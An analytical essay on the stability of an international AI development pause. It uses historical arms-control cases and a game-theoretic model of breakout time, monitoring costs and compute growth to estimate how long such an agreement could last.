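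Weapons laboratories kept working throughout. American scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out "hydronuclear" experiments, in which conventional explosives compress so little nuclear material that the nuclear energy released is tiny. They mainly wanted to know whether a weapon could go off in an accident. Soviet designers developed new weapons that they could not yet test.

In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, Khrushchev scolded him publicly. The Soviet government announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb two days later. More than fifty tests followed in about two months. One, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons and remains the largest man-made explosion. Its designers built the bomb in less than four months, partly from earlier work.

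The United States carried out an underground test within about two weeks, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy concluded that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating, and said that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He also thought that staying ready was unrealistic for a free society, because leading scientists would not spend years preparing for an experiment that might never happen and large laboratories could not remain on alert indefinitely. When the three governments agreed in 1963 to ban all but underground tests, the US military made its support conditional on safeguards that included active weapons laboratories, continued underground tests and the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly.

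Accumulated potential clearly made resuming nuclear tests more valuable to the Soviet Union. It had carried out fewer than half as many tests as the United States by 1958, so it had more to learn from a new series, and it had nearly three years of untested designs. But the timing suggests that the motive was political. Khrushchev acted during a confrontation over Berlin, within a few weeks of the building of the Wall, and under pressure from his own military. There is little sign that he had been waiting for untested designs to reach some critical number.

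The advantage was also temporary. The United States had a far larger arsenal, ran its own tests in 1962, and signed the partial ban the following year. The difference in readiness is probably more worrying for an AI halt. A government that knows when it will defect can prepare for that date, while the others have to keep staff and equipment ready for years. Doing so also shortens their own breakout times.

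### The naval treaties between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It banned most new battleship construction for ten years and capped individual battleships at 35,000 tons. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended this ban to 1936 and also limited the smaller warships of the three largest navies.

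The navies tested the limits in different ways. American designers got better performance out of the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, and Italy understated the size of its ships. Japan built submarine support ships that its shipyards could convert into light aircraft carriers, and later did. Japanese designers also began work on the Yamato class, battleships of more than 60,000 tons, before the treaties lapsed.

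Aircraft improved rapidly in the meantime, and no treaty limited their development. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large carriers. Between 1940 and 1945 it completed ten battleships and 141 carriers, most of them small. The treaties had held back one kind of naval power while progress in aircraft changed which ships were worth having.

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched for technologies that had jumped ahead after a pause, and examined whether navies caught up after the treaties ended. Total naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011 seemed to show catch-up building by the United States, and perhaps by Italy, but not by the other great powers. US tonnage rose from about 2.0 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945.

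Heninger stopped trusting the data after discussing them with a writer on naval history. The data mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and some values seemed wrong by a factor of ten. No available dataset for the period appeared accurate even to within a factor of two. Heninger also thought that the size of an industrial country's navy mostly reflects the international situation, since governments spend more on ships when they expect war. The wider search found that jumps after a pause were uncommon, though land speed records showed a partial, short-lived one.

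Even accurate data would not show how much of the American surge the treaties caused. The Depression and isolationist politics had kept the US fleet below its treaty limits for years, and a war with Japan would have led to a huge building programme in any case.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the naval treaties. The Japanese government resented its lower quota and had already seized Manchuria. Japan had much less shipbuilding capacity than the United States, so it had less to gain from an unrestricted race, and the treaties had limited how far the United States could outbuild it. Politics therefore explains the end of the treaties better than unused shipbuilding capacity does.

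Shipbuilding potential mattered more in the years that followed. In 1940 Congress approved an enormous expansion of the fleet, and Japanese naval planners expected their position relative to the United States to worsen sharply after 1941. This resembles Powell's first example, in which a country fights because it expects to be weaker later, although the treaties had ended years before.

### What carries over to AI

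Breakout time can easily be calculated for AI training too. Suppose training a forbidden model takes 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods known when a halt begins. A country that seizes a hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, needs about 116 days. Twice as many chips would halve that time, and methods ten times as efficient would cut it to 12 days with the original number of chips. Better methods shorten breakout time much as already enriched uranium does, by reducing the work still to be done.

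The analogy between existing models and enriched uranium is weaker. Enriching uranium to 20% is nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, whereas training a model to the legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is at most a tenth of the work of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. However, a capable model can help design better training methods, and enriched uranium has no comparable use in improving centrifuges.

AI chips also have far more everyday uses than Iran's centrifuges. Heinonen observed that Iran's nuclear infrastructure was much larger than the country needed, so the 2015 agreement could remove more than two-thirds of the installed centrifuges with little effect on ordinary Iranians. A similar cut in AI chips would take away services that people and companies rely on. Negotiators who wanted a breakout time of a year would probably have to leave most of the chips in place and try to control how their owners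 use them.

Software is even harder to remove. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, and inspectors could weigh what remained. A country that hands over a training algorithm can keep a copy, and a thief who copies one leaves the original in place. The change in Iran's breakout time after 2018 suggests that if a pause allowed research to continue, restoring the original chip limits later would not be enough to restore the original safety margin.

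Practical skill may be easier to lose. After Israel killed many of Iran's leading scientists, David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, said that "knowledge can't be bombed", but know-how can be destroyed. AI teams would likewise get out of practice during a halt, which would lengthen breakout time, though a government planning to defect could keep its teams working on secret or permitted projects.

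The largest difference is the threshold. Physics sets the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, so negotiators in 2015 could work backwards from about 27 kilograms to a number of centrifuges. Nobody knows how much training would produce a decisive lead or an AI that its makers cannot control, so the figure of 10²⁷ FLOP above is an assumption. If the true figure is ten times higher, breakout would take more than three years instead of 116 days. If it is ten times lower, the legal limit would already be too high.

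This uncertainty also affects a possible defector, which might break the halt, suffer the penalties and find that its new model offers no decisive advantage. That risk is a reason for caution, but the other parties cannot rely on that caution, because a government optimistic about its own research may believe that the threshold is close.

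## A model in which a pause agreement runs out of time

A country can comply fully with a pause and still get closer to a successful breakout every month, because its stock of chips keeps growing. Gan built a mathematical model of this in November 2026, extending the single-lab model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to two rival countries, a leader and a follower. Gan first calculates how long the follower would need to catch the leader by cheating, then how much monitoring would deter that cheating and whether the two governments would pay for it. In the main example, they would pay for enough monitoring only for the first 18.9 months.

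### Catching a leader that has stopped

The example begins when AI systems can automate the engineering work of building AI, a milestone forecasters call the Automated Coder. Gan measures capability on an index that is 0 at this milestone and 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to go from 0 to 1. The follower is six months behind, at −0.0585.

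The follower advances both through its own research and through diffusion, which means copying what the leader already knows, for example by distillation or by stealing algorithms. Diffusion is fastest when the follower is far behind, because there is more to copy. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

Suppose the leader stops and the follower continues. Let G be the gap between them, a the follower's own research speed in index points a month, and δ (delta) the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The gap then shrinks at a rate of a + δG, and the follower draws level after

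T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Gan's values are G = 0.0585, a = 0.001616 and δ = 0.1063. Diffusion therefore starts out closing about 0.0062 points a month, nearly four times as much as the follower's own research, and the formula gives a little under 15 months.

The follower is six months behind but needs more than a year to catch up, because it gains less from copying as the gap closes. Near the end, its progress depends almost entirely on its own slow research.

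The inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan chose a and δ so that the full model, which also includes growing compute, reproduces a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up.

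The six-month lag is realistic, since Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The 12-month figure is a judgement about something that has never happened. Together, the two figures imply that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured that share. In a simpler version of the model without growing compute, the share is 58% if the lag is eight months and 94% if it is four.

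### Why the time gets shorter

While both countries respect the pause, they stop research on capabilities and the follower stops adopting the leader's methods, so the gap stays at 0.0585. Their chip stocks keep growing, though. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but with diminishing returns, so that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. The follower's potential research speed therefore doubles every 12 months, a growth rate γ (gamma) of 0.0578 a month.

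If the follower starts a secret programme d months into the pause, its own research begins at a × e^(γd) and keeps accelerating while it catches up. With that change the formula becomes

T(d) = [1/(δ + γ)] × ln[1 + (δ + γ)G / (a × e^(γd))].

This formula gives 11.8 months if the follower breaks out on the first day, 8.4 months if it does so after a year and 5.5 months after two years. Gan's own calculation, which also accounts for research speeding up as the follower's models improve, gives 12.00, 8.61 and 5.74 months. These times are slightly longer because the follower starts with slightly weaker models than the simpler formula assumes.

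After two years the follower has 16 times as much compute and could do its own research four times as fast. But its catch-up time falls only by about half, because in this model extra chips do not help it copy faster.

In Powell's example of a country that expects to grow weaker, the balance of power shifts. In this model, only the time available for a response shrinks. Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal this, because the leader's advantage stays the same throughout. A treaty that required inspectors to find any violation within ten months would be adequate on the first day. If the follower began a violation a year later, it would already have caught up by the time inspectors found it.

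### What each government stands to gain

Gan next treats the pause as a game in which each government either complies or secretly advances. Each country gets 1 for surviving and another 4 for strategic control of the outcome. In an open race, each can expect half of that control. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all the value rises with the number of countries advancing.

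| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and nobody responds (B) | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. Without monitoring, however, each does better by advancing, because it gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances.

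Monitoring changes this by giving the other country a chance to respond. Let m be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make about a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The programme then escapes notice for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). If inspectors find it in time, the other country restarts its own development and both end up with the race payoff of 1.0. Complying is the better choice if

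m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is. The condition restates the inequality from the first section. With these payoffs, inspectors need a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, and halving the window doubles the monitoring this requires.

Monitoring costs each country 27 units of payoff for each monthly finding. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept monitoring above

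(C − R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month,

where η (eta) is the cost of 27. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring it needs is no more than this. The shortest window that allows one is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

### How long the agreement lasts

In the main example the follower's response window equals its catch-up time. The table combines the two halves of the model.

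| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed a month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 18.9 | 6.89 | 0.0556 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, cooperation is worth less than the race payoff of 1.0. (The simpler formula above reaches the critical window at month 18.) Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

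The cost of monitoring makes a large difference. Halving it shortens the critical window to 3.45 months and lets an agreement last until month 31.8. The limit falls there because the pause in the example lasts 36 months, and from month 31.8 the scheduled restart would arrive before a secret programme could catch up. In a longer pause, the simpler formula suggests that the agreement would run out at around month 36. Doubling the cost lengthens the critical window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the follower's window on the first day, so no agreement can begin. The same is true of any monitoring cost above 47, about 74% more than Gan assumes.

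These dates also assume that the leader can restart as soon as it learns of a violation. A one-month delay brings the limit forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9. Even a two-month response would be very fast by the standards of the Iran negotiations, where Heinonen's example left nine months to respond.

The level of deterrence is modest too. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make a breakout unattractive on average, but a government that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut the chance of success to 10% on the first day, the countries would need 0.192 findings a month, about three and a half times the most they would accept. At that maximum, a first-day breakout has a 51% chance of success. Deterrence this weak falls far short of Nitze's test for nuclear treaties. The governments in Gan's model can accept such odds because each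 knows exactly how the other values every outcome. A real government that was unsure of its rival's motives would probably want a much better chance of detection, and the agreement would then end sooner or never start.

Much better monitoring is conceivable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simpler version of the same game, in which verification could work almost in real time. The first country to defect would then have little head start, and would gain from defecting only if the decisive step took perhaps hours. In Gan's terms, such verification would make findings frequent and cheap, but it would still miss undeclared chips.

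### Rivals of similar strength

The main example gives the leader a generous margin because the follower depends heavily on copying. The follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace, which is what Gan's rule for diminishing returns gives for 1.7% of the leader's compute. China's position looks considerably stronger. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, or about a seventh as much. If Chinese developers used their compute equally well, the same rule would put their own research at about 37% of the American pace.

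Gan tests this by raising the follower's own research and lowering diffusion so that the follower's starting speed stays the same. The agreement lasts until month 8.0 if the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace, and until month 2.5 if it runs at 42%. At 37%, the agreement would end between those two dates.

Two countries with equal capability need another definition of a successful breakout, since any secret progress puts one of them ahead at once. Gan supposes that a lead becomes decisive once the defector has covered the ground that a full-speed programme would cover in its first Δ (delta, here a capital) months. The window d months into the pause is then

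(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)].

| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Window at month 24 | Last month of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 5.74 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, same compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | 1.22 | never possible |
| Equal, 6-month lead decisive | 6.0 | 1.71 | never possible |
| Equal, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 3.86 | 12.4 |
| Equal, 18-month lead decisive | 18.0 | 6.52 | 22.8 |

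Equal rivals lose time faster because they have nothing to copy from each other. All their progress comes from their own research, which speeds up as chips accumulate.

One response is to pause earlier, when dangerous capabilities are further away. *AI breakout time*, a proposal from September 2026, recommends a limit that leaves an estimated two to three years between permitted and dangerous AI. Its author chose such a long gap because the estimate could easily be wrong and the actual gap should be at least one year. If Δ is 24 or 36 months, the agreement lasts until about month 31 or month 46 under Gan's formula for equal rivals.

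A pause might also let the follower catch up with the leader. In Gan's model, the follower stays six months behind because it stops both doing research and copying the leader. A treaty that only capped the size of training runs would let the follower close the gap without breaking the agreement.

### When the threat to restart is empty

Iklé's question about what follows detection has a precise form in this model: the injured country has to prefer restarting its own programme to standing by. Restarting recovers half of the strategic control but means paying for development and running the risks of a race. Gan shows that it is worthwhile only if

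(chance of surviving a race) × (value of the recovered control) > extra development cost + extra risk to survival.

In the main example, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The right side is 0.6 for development plus 0.2 for the extra 20 percentage points of catastrophe risk, or 0.8. The left side is larger, so the threat is credible.

If the other numbers stay the same, the threat stops being credible once a race carries more than about a 53% chance of catastrophe. Gan's main example uses 40%, which he intends to represent the stakes as governments perceive them. In his simulation of the AI Futures Project scenario, which is behind the rest of the model, a race that begins on the first day of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, while cooperating for the full 36 months carries a 2.3% risk. With an 80% risk, the recovered control is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the development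 cost alone.

The leader would therefore rather let the follower win than join such a race. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to race becomes credible. But as racing gets safer, cooperation offers less advantage over it, and by month 10.4 the governments would no longer pay for the monitoring. The agreement can be sustained only for the roughly four months between those points.

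The agreement still runs out when the risks are lower. If unrestrained development has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of the scenario's 75%, a race between the two countries has a 28% chance. The threat to restart development is then credible from the outset, but the countries gain much less by avoiding a race, so the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. For the agreement to last in this model, a race must be bad enough that both sides will accept the burdens of a pause to avoid it, but not so bad that neither would start one in response to cheating.

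These results qualify the usual argument that greater danger makes cooperation easier. In the high-risk case, the threat to restart does not protect the pause during the first six months. A government could try to protect it during that period with another penalty, if it were willing to carry it out.

### Safety research as part of the treaty

Cooperation becomes more attractive if the countries use the pause to make AI safer. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% when both countries race to 27% after a 12-month joint pause with safety research, and to 7% after 24 months. Those figures are based on the assumption that a country that completes its development safely can end the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the risk is still 79% after a 24-month pause.

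Gan then considers a treaty that requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research. Without this requirement, the follower would learn at half the leader's rate. Over a 36-month pause, matching the leader cuts the remaining risk from 2.3% to 1.6%, a reduction of 32%. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the risk from cooperating from 10% to 6.8%. This raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and shrinks the critical window to 5.44 months, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

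The improvement comes about because governments have less reason to break out and are willing to spend more on monitoring. They can also afford to inspect the safety research, as long as this raises the total cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

Inspectors probably could not reliably separate safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and thinks regulators would have great difficulty telling them apart. It suggests making companies publish their code and results, so that anyone who used the safety budget for capability research would share the benefit with competitors. Companies might then keep their best methods out of the experiments, which would make the safety research less useful. Publication could also give new methods to anyone who later broke the agreement. Gan's calculation leaves out this effect because safety research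 does not change catch-up time in the model.

A more serious problem is that Gan lets the extra research lower risk only while both countries cooperate. He assumes that the follower returns to its own safety programme after a breakout. But the follower would keep what it had already learned, so breaking out or racing would become safer too. If, at the opposite extreme, matched research cut all three catastrophe risks in the game by 32%, the payoff would rise to 3.5 for a breakout and 1.4 for a race, while cooperation would still be worth 2.6. The critical window would then be 12.6 months, and the agreement could not begin even on the first day.

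The truth probably lies between these cases, since much safety work applies only to particular systems and a rushed programme might skip precautions it knew about. Still, safety research makes an agreement more stable only to the extent that the research helps a country that keeps the pause more than one that breaks it. Joint supervision of new systems may therefore help more than general techniques that either side could use alone.

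### Which results depend on the chosen numbers

In the model, the window shrinks whatever the payoffs and monitoring cost, as long as the follower does some research of its own and its compute keeps growing. If two secret programmes start from the same position, the one launched later has more compute at every stage and no further to go, so it catches up in less time.

Gan also proves that the window eventually shrinks to nothing, but this requires compute to grow without limit, and the window stops shrinking if that growth stops. The model leaves out lost skill, which would lengthen catch-up time, and newly discovered methods, which would shorten it.

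The 18.9-month date depends on numbers that Gan chose. He says that no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is equally hypothetical. If control is worth 6 instead of 4, the critical window lengthens to 8.6 months and, by the simpler formula, the agreement ends at about month 12. If control is worth 3, the window is 4.6 months and the agreement lasts until about month 29.

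The result also depends on the assumption that control would be split evenly in a race. A leader with a head start would presumably expect to win more often, which leaves the follower with less to lose by cheating. If the leader expects 55% of the control, the agreement ends at month 10.8, and at 60% it ends at month 2.9.

Gan also fixes the leader's response window at 12 months, although the leader's compute grows too. If a 12-month lead would be decisive for the leader and its window shrinks accordingly, the limit moves to month 12.4. The speed of AI progress at the start of the pause matters much less. Doubling the time the leader would need at full speed, from 18 to 36 months, moves the limit only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

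Compute growth is the easiest input to compare with data. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, well above Epoch AI's latest figure of 2.6x. If it grows 2.6x a year and the catch-up time on the first day is still 12 months, the agreement lasts longer under the simpler formula, until about month 25. If compute doubles every three months, Gan finds that the agreement ends at month 10.9.

Governments can also choose the growth rate. At 2x a year, the fastest growth in Plan A's schedule for its pause, the agreement would last about 34 months, a little over half of the five years. At the slowest, 1.26x, it would last nearly eight years. But Plan A would pause at the level of top human experts. In Gan's model, research at that level is ten times as productive as at the Automated Coder, so a starting window of 12 months may be far too long.

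Limits on chips also become more useful as a pause goes on. Gan calculates that halving diffusion, for example by protecting algorithms better, would lengthen the follower's initial catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity would add 1.3 months. By month 24, according to the simpler formula, slower diffusion adds about 0.7 months and slower growth about 3.6. Restraint in building data centres therefore helps more than good security in a long pause, but less in a short one.

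### Other equilibria and renewals

Even when cooperation is possible in the model, governments may still race. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing course alone. If each expects the other to cheat, each does better by cheating too, and both will have paid for monitoring. Affordable inspections remove one obstacle to an agreement, but the governments still have to expect each other to comply.

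The model also covers only one round of decisions at a time, with the same payoffs in every round. Real governments would review an agreement repeatedly. A country that valued many future years of cooperation would have more to lose by cheating, so renewals could keep an agreement going beyond Gan's date. Fear that the agreement would collapse at the next review could instead end it earlier. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and both governments immediately accept what they find. Mistaken or disputed findings would make an agreement harder to keep.

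### A lead that does not last

In the physical half of the model, suppose a follower breaks out on the first day and the leader, noticing nothing, waits the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader after a year, but the leader still reaches the top of the capability index first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace for the same capability and date. When the leader restarts, it has three years of accumulated chips to use.

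The payoff of 3.2 for a breakout, however, assumes that the follower gains complete strategic control. This assumption makes sense only if the follower can use its temporary lead before the leader passes it again, for instance to disable the leader's programme. If control goes to whoever reaches the top level first, the follower in this example gains no decisive advantage by cheating.

The leader would still be tempted, because it could reach the top through a secret programme while the follower waited. If only the leader's breakout counts, the 18-month window from the table of similar rivals applies, and the agreement lasts until month 22.8. Removing the follower's reason to cheat therefore adds only about four months.

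## What a defector would gain

In Gan's model, a successful breakout is worth the same on the first day of a pause as in its third year, and only the time it takes changes. Davidson's critique of Plan A implies that the value of a breakout also grows. Once AI systems can do AI research, a defector could use its accumulated chips to run far more of that research at once and would be further ahead by the time anyone noticed.

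### How much faster research could go

Davidson's calculation for Forethought uses a rule of thumb, which he attributes to the AI Futures Project, that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold rise would therefore make it about 25 times as fast (5²), and a ten-thousandfold rise about 625 times (5⁴), which Davidson rounds to 600. On Plan A's compute schedule, the world would reach those levels in 2033 and 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

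The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* research agenda, published the day after the scenario, gives a slightly different figure. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes the explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A small difference in the slowdown per tenfold cut compounds into a large one over four cuts.

| Speed-up per tenfold rise in compute | With 100 times the compute | With 10,000 times the compute | Time for a year's progress in the second case |
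|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (Gan's assumption) | 10 | 100 | 3.7 days |
| 3.5 (low end of the interval) | 12 | 150 | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 25 | 625 | 14 hours |
| 6 (AI Futures Project's best guess) | 36 | 1,296 | 7 hours |
| 8 (high end of the interval) | 64 | 4,096 | 2 hours |

Across the interval, the speed-up in 2040 varies by a factor of 27. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the estimate was for cuts in compute and Davidson's argument depends on it holding for increases too. A tenfold increase in chips may speed up a lab's research less than a tenfold cut would slow it, because the lab may run out of good experiments to add, whereas a cut would force it to drop experiments it badly wants to run.

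These figures also cover the whole world, but a defector has only its own chips. Plan A would distribute compute more evenly. According to Forethought, the American share would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. American compute would therefore grow about 4,400-fold and Chinese compute 25,000-fold.

Suppose that before the deal the United States would have needed a year to complete an intelligence explosion. With a tenth of the compute, China would have needed five years by Davidson's rule, so it would have had to start more than four years earlier to finish first. By 2040 the United States would need about 25 hours and China about 37, so a secret head start of half a day would be enough to put China ahead. The hours are not exact predictions, but the shift in the two countries' relative positions does not depend on them. Plan A would give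 the weaker party a realistic chance of winning by cheating, and the banned techniques would increase that chance.

### Whether AI research is short of chips

Many economists doubt that AI systems could set off an explosion through better software alone, because even a huge number of AI researchers would run short of chips for experiments. This is less reassuring during a halt with an overhang, because if a lack of chips holds research back, a defector with a stockpile has what it needs. Davidson also argues that the extra chips could make an explosion possible when none would have happened without the deal. But if an uncontrolled explosion was already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster would add little to the danger.

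Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace compute with researchers. They gathered wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to staff. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They used these to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, the two inputs can largely replace each other, while a value near zero means that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

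Whitfill and Wu's main model gave 2.58. A second model, based on how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, gave a result indistinguishable from zero. They do not know which is right. They also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute.

If the first model is right, a defector could make fast progress even without many chips, and a stockpile would be a smaller part of its advantage. If the second is right, the defector's gain depends largely on how it uses its stockpile. With a hundred times the chips, it could run a hundred times as many experiments on AI models of the permitted size. But if it trained AI models a hundred times larger, it could run no more full-size experiments than before.

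Reports from inside the companies give a rougher indication. Kwa (2026), of the AI-testing nonprofit METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025. Under simple assumptions, this means coding agents had made its researchers about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa cites a formula in which research speed equals labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, overall research at Anthropic was only 1.77 times as fast, since the agents do not supply more compute.

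Under the same formula, ten times the compute with no change in labour makes research 2.8 times as fast. Other estimates of how much labour matters imply a larger effect. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic's figures imply they would have to work roughly 40 times as fast. If the exponents for labour and compute add up to one, tenfold compute alone speeds up research 3.7 times on Redwood's guess and 6.5 times on Anthropic's figures. So the less someone expects AI labour to speed up research, the more reason they have to worry about stored chips. Extra chips would also run extra AI researchers, which would add something to the speed-up in each case.

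The acceleration might not sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that it would, even with no growth in compute or human staff, if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate is 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think the figure has been rising. A country that broke a halt at today's level of capability would therefore get a large boost from its chips, but probably not self-sustaining acceleration. A country that broke a pause at the level of top human experts, as in Plan A, would be much closer to it.

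Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that there was a good chance a lack of compute would not slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They calculate that if AI systems did all the research and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, with no additional chips. The calculation uses data from years when compute was growing quickly, which probably makes it too optimistic about software. If research ran 25 times as fast and the whole process shortened in proportion, the 17 months would become about three weeks.

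### What more chips cannot shorten

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, so three weeks would not be enough to finish even one. More chips can shorten a run somewhat by processing more data at each step, but every step still depends on the result of the one before. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) makes the general point that extra compute allows more experiments at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one finish sooner.

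Learning also takes time. Today's models gain lasting new skills mainly through further training, and the notes they keep during a task are a poor substitute. An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person may still have to wait for its successor to finish training before it can use what it has discovered.

The difficulty of coordination also limits what a defector would gain. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to run the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers (range two million to 200 million), if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. With a hundred times the chips, the central estimate would be two billion. Most of those researchers would repeat each other's work unless there were a way to divide up the problems and combine the results. Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, but still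 thinks there is a limit at any given time.

A short calculation shows how much these limits could matter. Let s be the share of the original time that extra chips cannot shorten, and k the speed-up of everything else. The overall speed-up is then

1 / [s + (1 − s)/k].

The table applies this to a year's progress, using Davidson's speed-ups of 25 and 625.

| Share of time that chips cannot shorten | 100 times the compute | 10,000 times the compute |
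|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |
| 20% | 85 days | 74 days |

With a 10% share, the first hundredfold rise in compute cuts breakout time from a year to seven weeks, and the next hundredfold rise cuts it by less than two more weeks. Breakout time would therefore fall quickly in the early years of a build-up and then level off. This counts against the claim that a halt becomes steadily less stable, at least as far as chips go. The levelling off is much less reassuring about any particular year, because even 37 days would leave other governments very little time to respond.

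Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back AI research, and they describe possible ways around them, such as repeatedly improving one model after its main training run. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when adding agents stops helping.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) analyses generation time, the time it takes for one AI system to produce a better one and for that system to start work on the next. In many economic models, capability rises towards infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this cannot happen unless generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each generation. Any real explosion would probably slow down once developers could not shorten generation time further.

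But a defector needs only a decisive lead, not infinite capability. If that lead takes four generations and each takes at least two weeks, breakout takes at least eight weeks. Extra compute could also make each generation a larger step, so fewer would be needed. Premise 2 therefore seems plausible for systems that can already do most AI research, with a breakout time of weeks or months. Breakout times of less than a day would require almost everything to speed up together, and I know of no evidence for that.

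### Greed and fear

A government might break a pause because it wants the advantage it would gain, or because it fears a rival will take that advantage first. If it were certain that its rival was complying, a government motivated only by fear would stay in the pause, but one that wanted the advantage would still defect.

Gan's payoffs include both motives, since a successful breakout is worth more than a joint pause. The following table leaves out greed and shows one country's payoffs. The other country's are the same.

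| | The other country keeps the halt | The other country breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the halt | 4 | 0 |
| Break the halt | 3 | 1 |

Both countries prefer a joint halt to any other outcome. It is worth 4 to each, while breaking the halt when the other keeps it is worth 3, so neither wants to break it alone. But if the other country breaks it, breaking it too is worth 1, and keeping it and being left behind is worth 0. Let p be the chance that the other country breaks the halt. Keeping it is then worth 4(1 − p), and breaking it is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so keeping it is better only if p is below 50%.

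Suppose an overhang makes being left behind much worse, so that the 0 becomes −6. The prize is the same, and each country would still rather keep the halt if the other does, but the limit on p falls from 50% to 12.5%.

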